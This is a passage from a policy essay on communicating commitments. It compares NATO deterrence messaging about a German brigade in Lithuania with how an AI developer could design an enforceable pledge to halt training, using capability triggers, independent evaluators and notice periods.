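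Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, MPF (2025), claims that showing a potential attacker a united national effort makes it less willing to attack. That may be true, but these surveys covered only Swedes, so they don't show how an attacker would respond.

In the earlier numerical example, if there were no headlines, a campaign that raised awareness from 30 to 38 per cent would raise the leader's penalty for backing down from 12 to 15.2, still short of the 20 that would make him fight. The campaign could matter in a closer case, such as the one where the chance that the news reached the latecomers and their relative anger were both 0.6. The penalty there was 19.2, and the campaign would raise it to about 21.2, just enough to make him fight, provided that people still remembered what they had learned.

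### Who should hear what, and when

| Audience | What it must know | Channel | When | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adversary's leaders | What would trigger a response, that the force can fight, and that they will be safe if they hold back | Diplomats and military contacts, backed by a public statement | Before they plan an attack, and preferably once the force can defend itself | Provocation, or a threat the government regrets |
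| Allied governments | Who will send which forces, how quickly, and who decides | Joint planning and exercises | From the decision to deploy, then regularly | Leaks, or less effort by the ally |
| Legislators and senior officials | The text of the promise, its cost, the likely losses and any way out | Debates, written questions and closed briefings | Before the promise takes effect, and every year | Leaks, or an agreement between parties to keep quiet |
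| Voters | Where the troops are, why, and that they would fight | Speeches, news and a plain public summary | At the decision, at each renewal and in the first hours of an attack | Worry, opposition, or forgetting |

Deciding when to tell the adversary is difficult, because early publicity may prompt an attack before the force is ready, as Khrushchev and Pym feared. A government facing this risk can warn the adversary privately once enough troops have arrived to resist an attack, and make the full announcement later.

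### A communication plan for a brigade in Lithuania

Germany's brigade in Lithuania is a useful example because Germany has already used most of these channels. According to the German defence ministry (BMVg), the two countries agreed on the brigade in 2023, its core entered service on 1 April 2025, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz attended the public ceremony in Vilnius. This publicity did not quickly make Germans well informed. The German survey described earlier began ten days after the brigade entered service, and Graf (2025), in *Deutschland in der militärischen Führungsrolle?*, calls the knowledge it found of the armed forces' missions extremely low.

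Germany should tell Moscow that its soldiers would resist an attack on Lithuania from the first hour, and that they will not cross the border if Russia does not attack. The military attaché can deliver this message and the chancellor can repeat it in public. The message should also address any Russian hope that Berlin would delay. German law normally requires the Bundestag to approve armed operations abroad, but when danger is imminent the government can act first and seek approval afterwards. The message should leave out dispersal sites, stocks and gaps in the unit.

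Statements about readiness have to be true, because Russia can check them. Junge Welt reported that when the multinational battlegroup joined the brigade, army chief Christian Freuding said the NATO forces there were ready to fight from that night. Table.Media's *Brigade Lithuania* (2026) reported in April that too few enlisted soldiers were volunteering to serve there. Both reports can be true, because the battlegroup can be ready while the rest of the brigade is short of people. A careful spokesman would say so and not claim readiness for the whole brigade before 2027.

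The Lithuanian government needs the details that Moscow should not get, including arrival dates, shortages and the chain of command. The German government should tell it about any shortage of volunteers before the press does. The two governments can also agree in advance on a statement for Lithuania to release if Russia attacks, reminding Germans of what their government promised.

The German parliament already has regular ways to follow the brigade. In January 2025 the government answered written questions from Bundestag members about the brigade's preparation, and the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces gave Lithuania its own section in the *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026). Ministers could add a closed briefing on likely losses and an annual vote on the promise itself. A vote would put consent on the record and show Moscow whether the opposition agreed. If support was weak, Moscow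 would see that too, but the government would have time to win people over or change the policy.

The government should give voters a short, memorable message that German soldiers live in Lithuania and will fight if Russia attacks. It should also explain why this matters to Germany. Graf found that support for protecting NATO's eastern flank depended on how threatened people felt by Russia, so facts about the brigade alone may not persuade many of them.

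Preparing for the first day of an attack is the more valuable work with voters. Officials can keep the treaty text, the record of the vote and film of the brigade ready for release within an hour. If this raised the chance of the news reaching people in time from 0.6 to 0.8 in the close case above, the leader's penalty for backing down would rise from 19.2 to 21.6 (12 + 20 × 0.8 × 0.6). That is about as much as a national campaign achieved, and voters would not have to remember anything from before the attack.

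### A communication plan for a pledge to halt

An AI developer could write a pledge that works even if the public forgets it. For example, it could promise to stop training any model that can break into well-defended computer networks on its own.

The company would need a measurable trigger, such as a rule that it must stop if the model completes at least 6 of 50 intrusion tasks. A dangerous model that succeeds on 20 per cent of such tasks would complete five or fewer, and so avoid a halt, only about 5 per cent of the time. A weaker model that succeeds on 5 per cent would trigger a halt by luck about 4 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the tasks are equally hard and that success on one does not affect another. The public would not have to remember what the company had meant by "dangerous", because anyone with the score could apply the rule.

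The pledge should also make stopping the default and name the person who must act. For example, it could require the head of security to halt the run within 24 hours of the result, and allow only the board to restart it, with written reasons. Outsiders then know who is responsible, and the company cannot continue the run by putting off a decision.

An outside evaluator would run the test and keep some tasks secret so that the company could not train its AI model to pass. In the earlier model, a company kept its pledge only if the chance of detection exceeded one half. Suppose that staff would expose a breach 10 per cent of the time, and that an evaluator would independently detect half of all breaches. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, just enough to make the company comply. The evaluator therefore removes the need for a large public that remembers the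 pledge. Its income must not depend on the company's goodwill, or it may prefer not to look too closely.

The company could still remove the pledge just before having to keep it, so it should publish any change 90 days before the change takes effect, giving the date and showing the old wording beside the new. The old rule should still apply to every model already in training. People who had never read the pledge could then see what they were about to lose in time to object. Anthropic gave its critics no such notice period before it removed its promise to pause.

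Finally, the evaluator should publish a signed statement every month saying whether any model had reached the trigger and whether training had stopped. A missing statement would itself be a warning. If the company broke the pledge, the evaluator would automatically send the facts and the pledge to regulators, customers and the press, leaving out anything that would help a hacker. This notice would remind people of the pledge even if breaking it caused no visible accident, just as news of an invasion would remind voters of a promise to Latvia.

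These rules make a breach easier to detect, but if customers ignore the notice, the penalty might be too small to deter the company. A contract or a law could set part of that penalty in advance, for example by letting customers leave without paying a fee.

### Where defence and AI safety differ

A general may gain by being vague about how he would respond. Vagueness lets him change and conceal his plans, and it gives his government a way out if carrying out the threat would be disastrous. An adversary can be deterred without knowing exactly what the general would do. Sagan argues that deterrence doesn't need uncertainty, since an adversary that is sure of unacceptable losses will also hold back.

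The same vagueness usually weakens a safety pledge. The pledge is meant to restrict the company that makes it, so if the company can choose its response at the threshold, it can choose to continue training. The company has no attacker to keep guessing, and the people the pledge protects need to be confident that the company will stop. It has good reason to keep the evaluator's test questions and the defences around its models secret, but not the trigger, the response or the deadline.

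The commitment trap also has different consequences in the two cases. A president who feels bound by a nuclear threat may kill many people to keep his word. A company that feels bound by its pledge loses some weeks of training, and it can resume if the alarm proves false. The loss could be more serious if a careless rival used those weeks to take the lead, which was Anthropic's argument against stopping alone. That risk is a reason to choose the threshold carefully and to persuade rivals to adopt the same one. Vague wording would reduce the risk only if the company used it to keep training.
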